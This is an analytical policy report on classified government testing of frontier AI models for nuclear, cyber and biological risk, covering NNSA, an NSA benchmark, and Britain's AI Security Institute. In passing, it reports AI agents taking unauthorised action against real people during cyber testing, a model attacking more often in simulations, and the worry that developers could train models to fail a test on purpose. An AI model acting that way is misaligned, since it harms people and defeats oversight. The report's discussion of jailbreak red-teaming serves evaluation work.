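A dispute unrelated to nuclear testing strained the partnership. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's products.

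An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement did not mention the nuclear tests. Read literally, the order would cover them, since testing Claude requires using it. That would be perverse, because a dispute with the company would stop the government from checking whether its model could help someone build a bomb, while the public kept using the model.

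The break was only partial. An official told the Associated Press in June 2026 that intelligence agencies had run a security exercise with Anthropic's Mythos model (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). NSPM-11, signed the same month, lets agency heads make exceptions for testing. NNSA could therefore have continued or resumed testing, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

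The classifier is less exposed to the dispute because Anthropic has the indicators and can run it on its own servers without help from NNSA. But the list of indicators dates from tests of models that Anthropic has since replaced, and without new red-teaming, nobody with access to the secrets would be updating it.

### What the developers' safety documents cover

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and how it was tested. Anthropic's cards became narrower in their coverage of nuclear and radiological risks during 2026. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 still set out to assess whether the model could help produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for such weapons, but the reasons in its summary are about biology: the model's scores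 on biology tasks and an expert trial in which it made critical errors. Anthropic also acknowledged that "information access restrictions" partly explained its limited understanding of who might build such weapons and what help they would need.

By May, the equivalent passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 referred only to chemical and biological weapons. The same is true of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Its weapons thresholds are called CB-1 and CB-2, and neither its summary nor its table of contents mentions nuclear testing or NNSA. Anthropic may regard nuclear risk as the government's job, or as less urgent than biology. Either view would be defensible, but if the government's tests have lapsed, there may now be nobody examining a risk that the company has left to NNSA.

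Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists radiological and nuclear information among the risks the framework covers, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* retains a capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers, includes an entry, apparently Google's, on open-ended assessments led by experts in biology, radiology and nuclear matters. Two of the three public benchmarks in that entry are biology tests. An entry in the November edition, also apparently Google's, again includes nuclear and radiological capabilities.

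Experts hired by a company can do useful work, but those who know the classified answers may not be free to tell the company how the model did. NNSA staff can at least discuss the results with each other.

OpenAI has close ties with the weapons laboratories, but mostly as a supplier. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's reasoning models to speed up national security research. According to OpenAI, scientists at all three weapons laboratories share the system. In a separate announcement, OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety in the laboratories' nuclear security work, and that it would review the proposed uses selectively. An earlier safety study that Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) undertook with OpenAI was about biology.

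Scientists who use a model every day in a weapons laboratory will learn a good deal about its knowledge, but this use doesn't test it for uplift. A physicist who finds the model helpful also has classified data, colleagues and decades of training, so her experience is weak evidence of how much it would help someone with none of these.

Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy its classifier, and planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may well be easy to copy, but the indicators came from NNSA, and Anthropic itself proposes that each developer work with the agency.

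### Do chatbots add to nuclear risk?

There is a serious case that this effort addresses a small problem. The basic physics of nuclear weapons dates from the 1940s and is in libraries. Even in the *Progressive* case, the government conceded that the underlying science was public. Most people can't build a bomb because they lack plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply. Producing either material takes large, expensive and conspicuous plants.

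Suppose a group has a one in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 10% chance of turning it into a working weapon. If a chatbot tripled the second figure to 30%, the group's overall chance of building a weapon would rise by only one in 50,000.

The objection is much weaker for anyone who already has material. In the same example, the model would add 20 percentage points to the chances of success of a group that had stolen some. However, most holders of such material are states, which have their own physicists and can run an open-weight model without any American company seeing their questions. The remaining concern is thieves and perhaps a state early in a weapons programme. They are few, but a success by any one of them would be a catastrophe.

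A model might also help with the material, since producing it is a technical problem and buying the equipment is partly a logistical one. The group would still need a plant, as sceptics rightly point out, but the one-in-10,000 figure might change if the group could get engineering advice from a model at any time.

Even though the science is public, a model could still help a beginner by combining scattered facts and correcting the errors in them. NNSA probably has the best evidence on whether current models can do this. If its testers found that Claude repeated the usual mistakes, that would strongly support the sceptics, but they can't cite the result because it is secret.

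A reassuring result might also mean only that the model lacked the laboratories' design data, and it would then be little evidence of how well the safeguards work. It would also become outdated as models got better at reasoning. Anthropic credits Claude Mythos 5.1 with improved scientific reasoning, and a 2024 finding about Claude 3 Sonnet is poor evidence about a model released two years later.

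Both partners had reasons to present the work as important. Counterproliferation is part of NNSA's mission, and Anthropic was seeking government business. A week before it disclosed the tests, the company had launched a partnership to offer Claude to intelligence agencies. These interests are a reason to want evidence beyond the partners' joint assurances, though the risk may still be real.

The sceptics are probably right that a chatbot adds very little to the danger from a lone user with no nuclear material. A classifier on Claude is also most likely to catch that kind of user. The sceptics' argument is weaker for radiological weapons. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources in many places, so material is a smaller obstacle, and a device that spreads it needs no nuclear explosion. Such a device would do far less harm than a nuclear bomb, but advice could make more difference to whether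 an attack happened. Anthropic's published figures are for "nuclear weapons queries" and include no separate detection rate for radiological ones.

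## The NSA's classified test of cyber capability

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 calls for a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Three days later he rescinded NSM-25, a public order for classified testing of nuclear risk. Executive Order 14409 followed the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders can fix them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had held the model back from public release and shared a preview with 150 organisations involved in cyber defence.

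According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), the Washington Post had reported in May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should run such tests. Trump gave the NSA the central role.

### What section 3 requires

Three officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process", according to the Federal Register. They were the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models. The three had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director in the White House and the commerce secretary (acting through NIST, CAISI's parent body). The Congressional Research Service's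 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they had to do the work within existing budgets.

The officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The public definition gives no further detail. It depends only on cyber capability, so a small model built for hacking could qualify, while a much more capable general model that was poor at hacking would not.

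The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. He doesn't need their agreement. The treasury and commerce secretaries aren't on this second list, so NIST can influence the design of the test but isn't guaranteed a part in the decision.

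It isn't entirely clear which decision the director makes. The sentence about him directly follows the one about the threshold, so read literally, he sets the threshold and nobody in particular applies it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes him to also decide whether a given model crosses the threshold, which is probably what the drafters meant.

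The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose them. These partners are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get early access to strengthen their defences. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may be weeks before public release, although press accounts often describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

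An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. Breaking Defense reported that his AI adviser, David Sacks, welcomed the cut because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. So the length of the window reflects release schedules more than the time a thorough test needs. The Congressional Research Service says that too short a review is one way the arrangement could miss a risk.

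Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. That disclaimer covers only section 3, and the government has other powers, such as the export controls it used against two Anthropic models ten days later.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company is training a model called Lark. It plans to give Lark to some banks and utilities on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. In January, it asks the government whether Lark is covered.

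The order doesn't specify what the company must hand over at this point, whether the NSA tests a version without safeguards, or how many attempts the model gets. The number of attempts can matter more than the pass mark. If Lark breaks into a practice network on one try in ten, it will probably fail a test that allows a single attempt. But a real attacker can keep trying, and in ten independent attempts Lark would succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

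The NSA has no deadline for its answer. If the agency answers on 15 February, the banks and utilities are due to get the model only two weeks later. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property only for access to models that are already covered. A company that hands over Lark to find out whether the model is covered would have to negotiate the same protections for that step.

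The company could decide not to ask, but Section 3 doesn't require the developer's consent for the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, the chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that a company can refuse to join the programme but "can't decline the label". He is right about models already on sale. Before release, the NSA would have to assess a model it can't run, so a company that said nothing could in practice delay the label until launch.

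Suppose the company does ask, and the director designates Lark. The order attaches no duty to the designation. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean a full list of results or a one-word answer. There is no rule on whether the NSA announces the designation or whether the designation also applies to a smaller model that the company derives from Lark.

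The order places "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure during the 30 days but doesn't specify them. The most important omission is whether the NSA may use Lark in its own operations. A flaw that Lark finds in a popular router would help the agency's foreign spying as well as its defensive work. Another section sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the repair of such flaws, but section 3 doesn't require the NSA to send the clearinghouse what it finds while testing. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, the expert Jen Roberts expects the order to give the United States an offensive advantage.

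If the evaluators discover on day 25 that Lark can take over a bank's payment system, Section 3 gives them no power to stop the release on 1 March and no procedure for asking the company to wait. The order also has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners and no rule for settling disagreements over them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that early access could give the chosen companies a competitive advantage. Elsewhere, the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, so the "covered" label marks Lark as a useful defensive tool as well as a danger.

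### What has happened since June

A similar process took place before the framework existed. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and told the government who the partners were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites the request, which came two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, as evidence that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The argument that OpenAI was under pressure is strong, but the company did agree to the request, and neither company statements nor press reports from the time establish that the NSA had tested GPT-5.6 against its benchmark or designated it.

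On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House withheld it from the public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they know at least roughly what the rules are, but their smaller rivals may not.

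The White House told major developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. This exclusion is odd from a security point of view, because testing before release would be especially valuable for models that developers can't recall once people have downloaded them.

The headline of that article comes from Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, who told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." He described many conversations with developers but did not name them or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy on government computers or testing classified networks. His remark is therefore weak evidence that the testing programme was operating.

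The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed things outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI, and is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Trump also told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The NSA's AI centre is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing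 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The most recent public result of the NSA's work with developers came on 2 December, when the agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and the companies had concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google issued a joint statement backing the agencies' call for better encryption, which AP's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) described as a rare joint statement. There is no public sign that the classified benchmark played any part in the companies' discoveries.

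By early December, no covered frontier model was publicly known. The NSA may have designated none, or it may have designated several and told only their developers. Mythos presumably meets the threshold, since its hacking ability prompted the order, but this is a guess because the threshold is not public.

### The Mythos test on classified systems

A separate exercise provides the best public evidence of what a secret cyber test can find. In June, an unnamed US official told AP that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government computer systems. The test was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort with other companies to secure critical software. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

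Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had given a more alarming account at a hearing on 11 June. He told the committee that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Warner's claim is stronger than the official's in two ways. Warner described breaking in, which means that the attack worked, whereas a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker might be able to use, and many are unreachable or blocked by another defence. Warner also said "almost all" systems, while the official said "certain vulnerabilities". The official's version is safer to rely on because it distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, which Warner's remark does not. But the official was anonymous and may have wanted to calm people down, and Warner was repeating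 someone who would know.

Both accounts leave out what access the model had at the start. Classified networks are generally cut off from the internet, so an outsider must first get in through a person, a device or a supplier. If the testers gave Mythos a login inside the network and a description of its software, they tested what an intruder could do after gaining access. That result is useful, but it doesn't show whether Mythos could break in unaided.

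Most public cyber tests use a range, a practice network that evaluators build and fill with known flaws. If they plant 20 flaws and the model finds 15, they know it missed a quarter. They can reset the range to test the next model under the same conditions, and a model that wrecks a server there damages no real system.

A real government network is messier than a cyber range. It may have software written for a single agency, forgotten accounts, and connections between systems that no diagram shows. A model can't have memorised the solution from the internet, as it might with a published exercise. Evaluators can also learn whether the security staff notice the intrusion, which is hard to test on a range because the staff there usually know about the test. Any flaws the model finds are real, so the agency can repair them. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI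 models* quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who named access to classified systems as something the government can contribute and companies can't.

However, finding 15 flaws in a real network doesn't show how many the model missed, because nobody knows the total. The result also depends on the network, since even a mediocre model will look formidable if an agency has neglected its updates for years. To measure what Mythos adds, evaluators would have to give an older model and a team of human experts the same systems and the same number of hours. Neither the official nor Warner mentioned any such comparison. It would be useful because more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

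Live tests also carry risks. In October, the NSA, CISA and CAISI advised organisations to use AI for red-teaming only where actions outside the intended scope could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That advice covers tests of the controls on AI agents, but the same caution would be a reason to attack a copy of a classified network rather than one in use.

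The NSA has continued to use Mythos experimentally. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency is testing the defences of US military networks and assessing how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to a newer version during the export-control dispute, so a decision elsewhere in government can cut off even a cleared evaluator's access to the model it is testing.

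### Should the threshold be secret?

One reason for secrecy is that developers could train their models on the test. A developer that wants to avoid the label wants a low score, and if it had the tasks, it could train its model to fail them without removing the underlying skill. Even a well-meaning developer might spoil a published test by accidentally including it in the next model's training data.

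Secrecy also protects what the government knows. Hickok, who otherwise criticizes the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If the benchmark includes unpatched flaws, publishing it would reveal them to attackers.

Both arguments for secrecy are strong for the tasks but much weaker for the threshold. For example, the NSA could announce that a model is covered if it breaks into a defended network of a given size without human help in at least half of its attempts. That would not reveal any task or flaw. A developer might then try to keep its model just below the threshold, but it would struggle to do so without having seen the test. Publishing the threshold might also hint at which attacks the government fears most, but it would probably reveal little, since officials already warn openly about AI that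 finds software flaws. Neither argument applies to the framework, which has no classified content to protect.

The most practical objection to a secret threshold is that developers can't plan for it. Ropes & Gray notes that they may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the criteria won't go through the public consultation that usually accompanies federal standards. Lark's company would have to leave 30 days free in its schedule for a label it might never receive. It could ask the NSA early, but an answer about its January model may not apply to its March model. A foreign developer might not want to ask, because it would have to hand its model to an American spy agency. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council praised the order in June for giving developers clear expectations, but that claim is easier to defend for the three companies that reviewed the draft framework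 than for other developers.

Outsiders also can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. Suppose the benchmark has 50 equally hard tasks and a pass mark of 30. A model with a true success rate of 55% on such tasks should fail, but it would reach 30 by luck more than a quarter of the time. A model with a true rate of 65% should pass, but it would fall short nearly a fifth of the time. If the benchmark were public, statisticians could point this out and ask for more tasks or repeated runs. NSA staff may well have done so, but a company that got the wrong label would have no way of knowing.

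Favouritism would be just as hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's, or holding back one company's model while a rival's goes ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that critics had sued over the secrecy, alleging that it could hide corruption. The administration could address many of these concerns by publishing the framework.

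CAISI's public testing might have been a partial check on the NSA's. If a model did badly on public cyber tests but still got the label, or did well and didn't get it, outsiders would have had reason to question the NSA's result. But the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, outsiders have lost the most obvious official results to compare with the NSA's.

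On balance, the tasks should stay secret and the threshold should be public in general terms. Trump wouldn't have to amend his order to allow this, because its text requires a classified benchmarking process but not a classified threshold.

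## Biological and chemical tests, and the British arrangement

Biologists publish most of what they know in open journals. If an AI model answers a question about a virus, a tester can usually check the answer in a library or with a university scientist. A company can therefore run biology tests and expert trials, like those behind Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, without government secrets.

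The physical obstacles are also smaller than for nuclear weapons. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that biological threats start from naturally abundant materials and need only common laboratory equipment. They regard practical skill as one of the main barriers for a beginner. A model might lower that barrier by helping a beginner recover from mistakes, but it would do little by reciting a textbook.

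### What is left to protect

Some biological information still needs protection. If a test scenario closely follows a plot that an intelligence agency uncovered, the questions reveal what the agency knows. A question based on defensive research could show which diseases existing vaccines or detectors handle badly.

The testers' judgement about which steps matter is also valuable to an attacker. If a procedure has 40 published steps, and specialists know that beginners nearly always fail at the same three, evaluators would sensibly concentrate on those three. An attacker who saw the test could then learn which steps to concentrate on.

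American officials can classify threat intelligence and the government's own defensive research under the ordinary rules for national security information. They might also classify government scientists' list of the decisive steps, but a company's biologists could compile a similar list from the same journals. Officials couldn't classify the company's list, because biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data.

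Much of what biological testers hold back is therefore probably sensitive rather than classified. A developer's engineers may read a sensitive finding without a clearance if the testers choose to share it. No agency has published the design or results of a classified biological test of a commercial model, so the public evidence comes from unclassified work.

### The Los Alamos experiment

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos of how well AI could help people in a physical laboratory. The plan was to watch experts and novices use GPT-4o, which could take voice and images as well as text, while they carried out harmless tasks that stood in for more dangerous ones. OpenAI's earlier tests had covered only written answers, and describing a laboratory technique is much easier than performing it.

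For the eventual, smaller experiment, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use both the internet and ChatGPT o1, a text-based reasoning model. Each participant had about three days to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, and could try again after a failure. A laboratory instrument then tested for the protein.

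| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one at the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed the task within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The measured uplift was 40 percentage points at the first attempt but only 20 points, or one person, on the last two measures. Chance could easily explain even the larger gap. If ChatGPT had made no difference, at least three of the four people who succeeded at the first attempt would still have been in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time.

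The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results and say only that its findings are "consistent with" uplift. Five months before the paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), was more confident that the findings showed ways AI can uplift novices, a position that is harder to defend given the study's size.

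The task was also too easy to measure uplift well. Experts helped participants who got stuck, and most of the internet group finished within two attempts, which left little room for ChatGPT to improve on that group's results. The researchers suggest making future tasks harder by limiting time or supplying incomplete materials.

Their observations of how people used the models are more informative than the scores. In preparatory sessions, volunteers found the voice and video version of ChatGPT distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, though its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, though this would probably inconvenience a great many students.

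More controversially, they argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is hard to measure. They prefer detailed observation, with group sizes based on how persistent an attacker might be. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people, to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But at that rate, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of including no such case (0.99¹⁰⁰).

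A formal trial is possible, though expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, with independent adjudication and a statistical plan registered in advance. The trial was the largest public one of its kind in dual-use synthetic biology, meaning work with both beneficial and harmful uses.

Either kind of study takes too long to repeat for every model. The Los Alamos paper on o1 appeared four months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or more large experiments, identifying exactly where AI helps, and turning those steps into an automated test for later models. This is a good plan, but it would produce a list of decisive steps that testers might not want to publish.

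### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute within its science and technology department in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They include former weapons inspectors and code breakers. For some biosecurity jobs, an existing security clearance is an advantage.

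AISI scientists work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation, to assess what AI can do in dual-use science, according to a minister's letter (UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*). AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research on cyber risks, and with the Home Office on crime. AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* also lists "the national security community" as a partner, without naming the agencies. Outside contractors may also contribute, since DSIT sought one to develop the institute's chemistry and biology tests in its tender *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*.

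The institute publishes a good deal about biology despite these ties. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combines two years of test results. On its private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%. The best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or about 61%. On questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

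AISI also asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible version were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, the model users were less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the model group would have, an uplift of 24 percentage points.

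This is much stronger evidence of uplift than the Los Alamos pilot, but it covers writing instructions rather than carrying them out. On practical work, the institute reports only that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for a comparison group, and more motivated participants may have both used the model more and been more likely to succeed anyway.

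### What AISI withholds, and why

The institute's reasons for withholding information vary. It leaves out the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". Its early policy (AI Safety Institute, 2024) kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Under that policy, it would publish selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. The research agenda omits the institute's work on dual-use science and attributes the document's wider gaps to the "sensitivity" of the work.

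None of these documents separates what is formally classified from what the institute has chosen not to publish. If a biology result is missing, an outsider can't tell whether it contained an official secret, a company's trade secret or information useful to an attacker. Only an official secret would necessarily stop a regulator without security clearance from reading it.

The Trends Report also doesn't name the models behind its results, so readers can follow the general trend but can't use it to choose between two chatbots. The institute is more open about which models it puts through cyber tests. AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 2026 cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two posts labelled as chemistry and biology that year, both from October, are about specialised tools. One found that filtering a biological model's training data was an effective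 safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

Companies give the institute access voluntarily, so its close relations with them could discourage it from publishing bad news. But in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also disclosed an incident in its own cyber testing, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Both disclosures are encouraging signs of independence, though neither concerns biology.

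### How the findings reach developers

AISI tells developers about weaknesses directly and often. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep working.

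The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to fix software, change how it enforced its policies and retrain some of its misuse classifiers. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request, but developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

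Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both AISI and CAISI. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the government testers could see the scores its classifiers gave to their attacks, and the teams communicated daily at critical times. One attack prompted Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking it. Both companies had an interest in making these partnerships look productive, but they describe specific changes, and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorses their accounts.

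This exchange is far easier than the one between NNSA and Anthropic over nuclear weapons, because an engineer can fix a jailbreak without knowing whether the model's answer was scientifically correct. The institute's measure of compliance with harmful requests doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. The company needs a biologist to judge that, but telling the company which answers would overcome a real obstacle could reveal the decisive steps.

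AISI has no power to act on what it finds. Its 2024 policy says that it isn't a regulator, doesn't certify any system as safe and isn't responsible for companies' release decisions. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI also passes findings to national security partners and foreign counterparts, and AISI's research agenda mentions the US government.

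### The American division of labour, and joint tests

The United States divides this work between CAISI, which deals with companies, and the NSA, whose classified test covers only cyber capability. Biological testing therefore falls to CAISI. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models in areas that included chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's account of those tests does not include results.

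The British arrangement has a practical advantage. If a defence scientist warned AISI about a particular biological capability, the institute could add it to the next test and tell the developer how the model did, without explaining why it tested for that capability. In the United States, the same warning might have to pass from a security agency to CAISI before it reached the company. But the American division makes it easier to tell which tests are classified, and it's unclear how well the British approach would work for nuclear weapons, which aren't among the risks listed in AISI's research agenda.

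The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. Later that year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that its cyber capability trailed that of the leading closed American models.

The two institutes combined their work less closely when they tested safeguards in 2025. NIST describes this work as a partnership with AISI, but according to OpenAI, the British team attacked its biological safeguards while CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. At Anthropic, both institutes tested the same classifiers, which gives a better check on each team's work. If each had a 60% chance of finding a given flaw and they worked independently, the chance that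 at least one found it would be 84%. The real benefit was probably smaller, because Anthropic gave both teams similar information and they may have tried similar attacks.

No joint classified test of biological or chemical risk is publicly known. To run one, each government would have to let the other's evaluators see the relevant secrets, and both would have to agree on what to tell the developer.

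## What a classified test adds to a safety case

A classified test supplies one piece of evidence in a larger argument about whether a model is safe to release. Developers can set out that argument in a safety case, a method borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) adapts the method to models that might help hackers. It starts from a broad claim that nobody can check directly and divides it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. It also records "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

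A safety case may claim that "this model gives no significant help towards a nuclear weapon". *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this kind of claim an inability argument, meaning that the model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards. Evaluators can't check the claim by letting people try to build bombs, so they use safer substitutes called proxy tasks. If the model can't do these tasks even after fine-tuning, evaluators infer that it can't help much with a weapon either.

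### The argument under one claim

The nuclear claim rests on at least five narrower ones.

| Sub-claim | Open evidence | What the open evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives little help with getting nuclear material | Security experts' judgement, tests of hacking and planning | How particular sites are guarded |
| It knows little beyond ordinary nuclear engineering | Written exams | Whether exam scores predict useful help |
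| Its answers about weapons would not get a beginner past the usual mistakes | Reviews by uncleared physicists | Which answers are right and which mistakes matter |
| The testers got the best out of the model | Records of prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Whether a state with better data could get more |
| The developer will release the version tested | The developer's own records | Very little |

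Only a classified test can properly support the third sub-claim. The others matter too, and a developer with strong evidence for the first may feel it needs little else. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which draws on workshops with nuclear security experts, supports the sceptics' point that most people lack nuclear material. So does *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a mathematical model of covert weapons programmes.

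xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) uses this reasoning. xAI did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and cited strong existing controls on proliferation as a reason to consider the risk of misuse low. But the Forum warns that AI might help people plan the theft of material, so the first sub-claim needs its own testing.

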